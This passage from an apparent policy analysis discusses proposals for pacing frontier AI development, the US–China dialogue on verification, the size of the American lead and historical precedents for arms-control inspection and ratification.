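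In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Amodei argued that pacing AI would require cooperation between the United States and China, but also that other countries should actively prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

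In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law for frontier laboratories in the United States. It would require:

- risk assessments and outside testing;
- evaluators who work inside the laboratories;
- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

He opposes a general pause. Through the evaluators, a leading state would intrusively verify its own companies, so China would see nothing directly. But Plan A and the certification scheme both depend on governments being able to monitor their own developers, because a government can't vouch to a rival for facts it hasn't collected.

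The US-China dialogue could take up several of the verification proposals, such as the advance notice of training runs that Scher and colleagues suggest and Daley's joint tests of monitoring equipment. Both would fit under an agreement to exchange views on risks, and testing on a purpose-built cluster would not expose a working laboratory. But the tests would require the United States to discuss hardware with China, and Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks.

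### The fear of losing a lead

David Sacks, who left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March and now co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, for instance by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The charge has some merit, since established laboratories could pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor. But the plan would also let the government stop the largest laboratories' training runs, and rivals with little reason to help Anthropic backed its September call. The rules might reduce the danger even if Sacks is right about the motive.

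India made a similar complaint about the NPT. A domestic law could meet the objection by applying only above a high compute threshold, which would exempt small companies. This is harder for an international agreement, because a non-proliferation regime is meant to keep states that are below the threshold from crossing it.

The more common argument against restraint is that a rival would use the time to catch up. On Epoch AI's estimate, the American lead averages seven months, or about 213 days. If American companies waited 90 days and Chinese companies did not, the wait could use up

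90 / 213 ≈ 42%

of the lead, and a 60-day wait 28%. Three 90-day waits would be more than enough to erase it. These figures are upper limits, since a laboratory could continue other research while it waited, and slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. They nevertheless show why even supporters of a slowdown want China to join.

Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Other evidence suggests the lead is slim. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, according to Stanford HAI figures quoted in the Fudan analysis. The United States could easily lose a slim lead during a pause, but it would also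 have less to protect by refusing one. Which matters more depends on whether a government expects a few months to be decisive.

The American and Chinese governments each assumed that a limit on AI would favour the other. Trump dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. Both governments later softened their language. Verification could reduce this suspicion only if both first agreed to be bound by the same limit.

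### How negotiating positions change

Neither government's published account records a request to inspect the other's data centres, so their silence should not be read as a refusal or a final position. The United States and the Soviet Union both changed their positions on inspection during the test-ban talks. Today's governments may also be willing to accept more than they say publicly, because a negotiator who reveals early what their government would accept has less to trade.

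A government's offer to be inspected does not prove that it is willing to be. The United States retreated from its own first inspection proposal for the INF Treaty, and governments sometimes make such offers because they expect the other side to refuse.

A state that signs a treaty may still not ratify it. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but in 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying it, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. An AI treaty with inspections would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. A president could make a political agreement without those votes, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president could abandon it.

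Small practical steps would be better evidence of what the two leading states are prepared to accept. The states could name the offices that will answer the incident channel, agree on what counts as an incident and rehearse an alert. Advance notice of one large training run would be a larger step, since it would disclose something about a laboratory's plans and the other country could compare it with its own intelligence.
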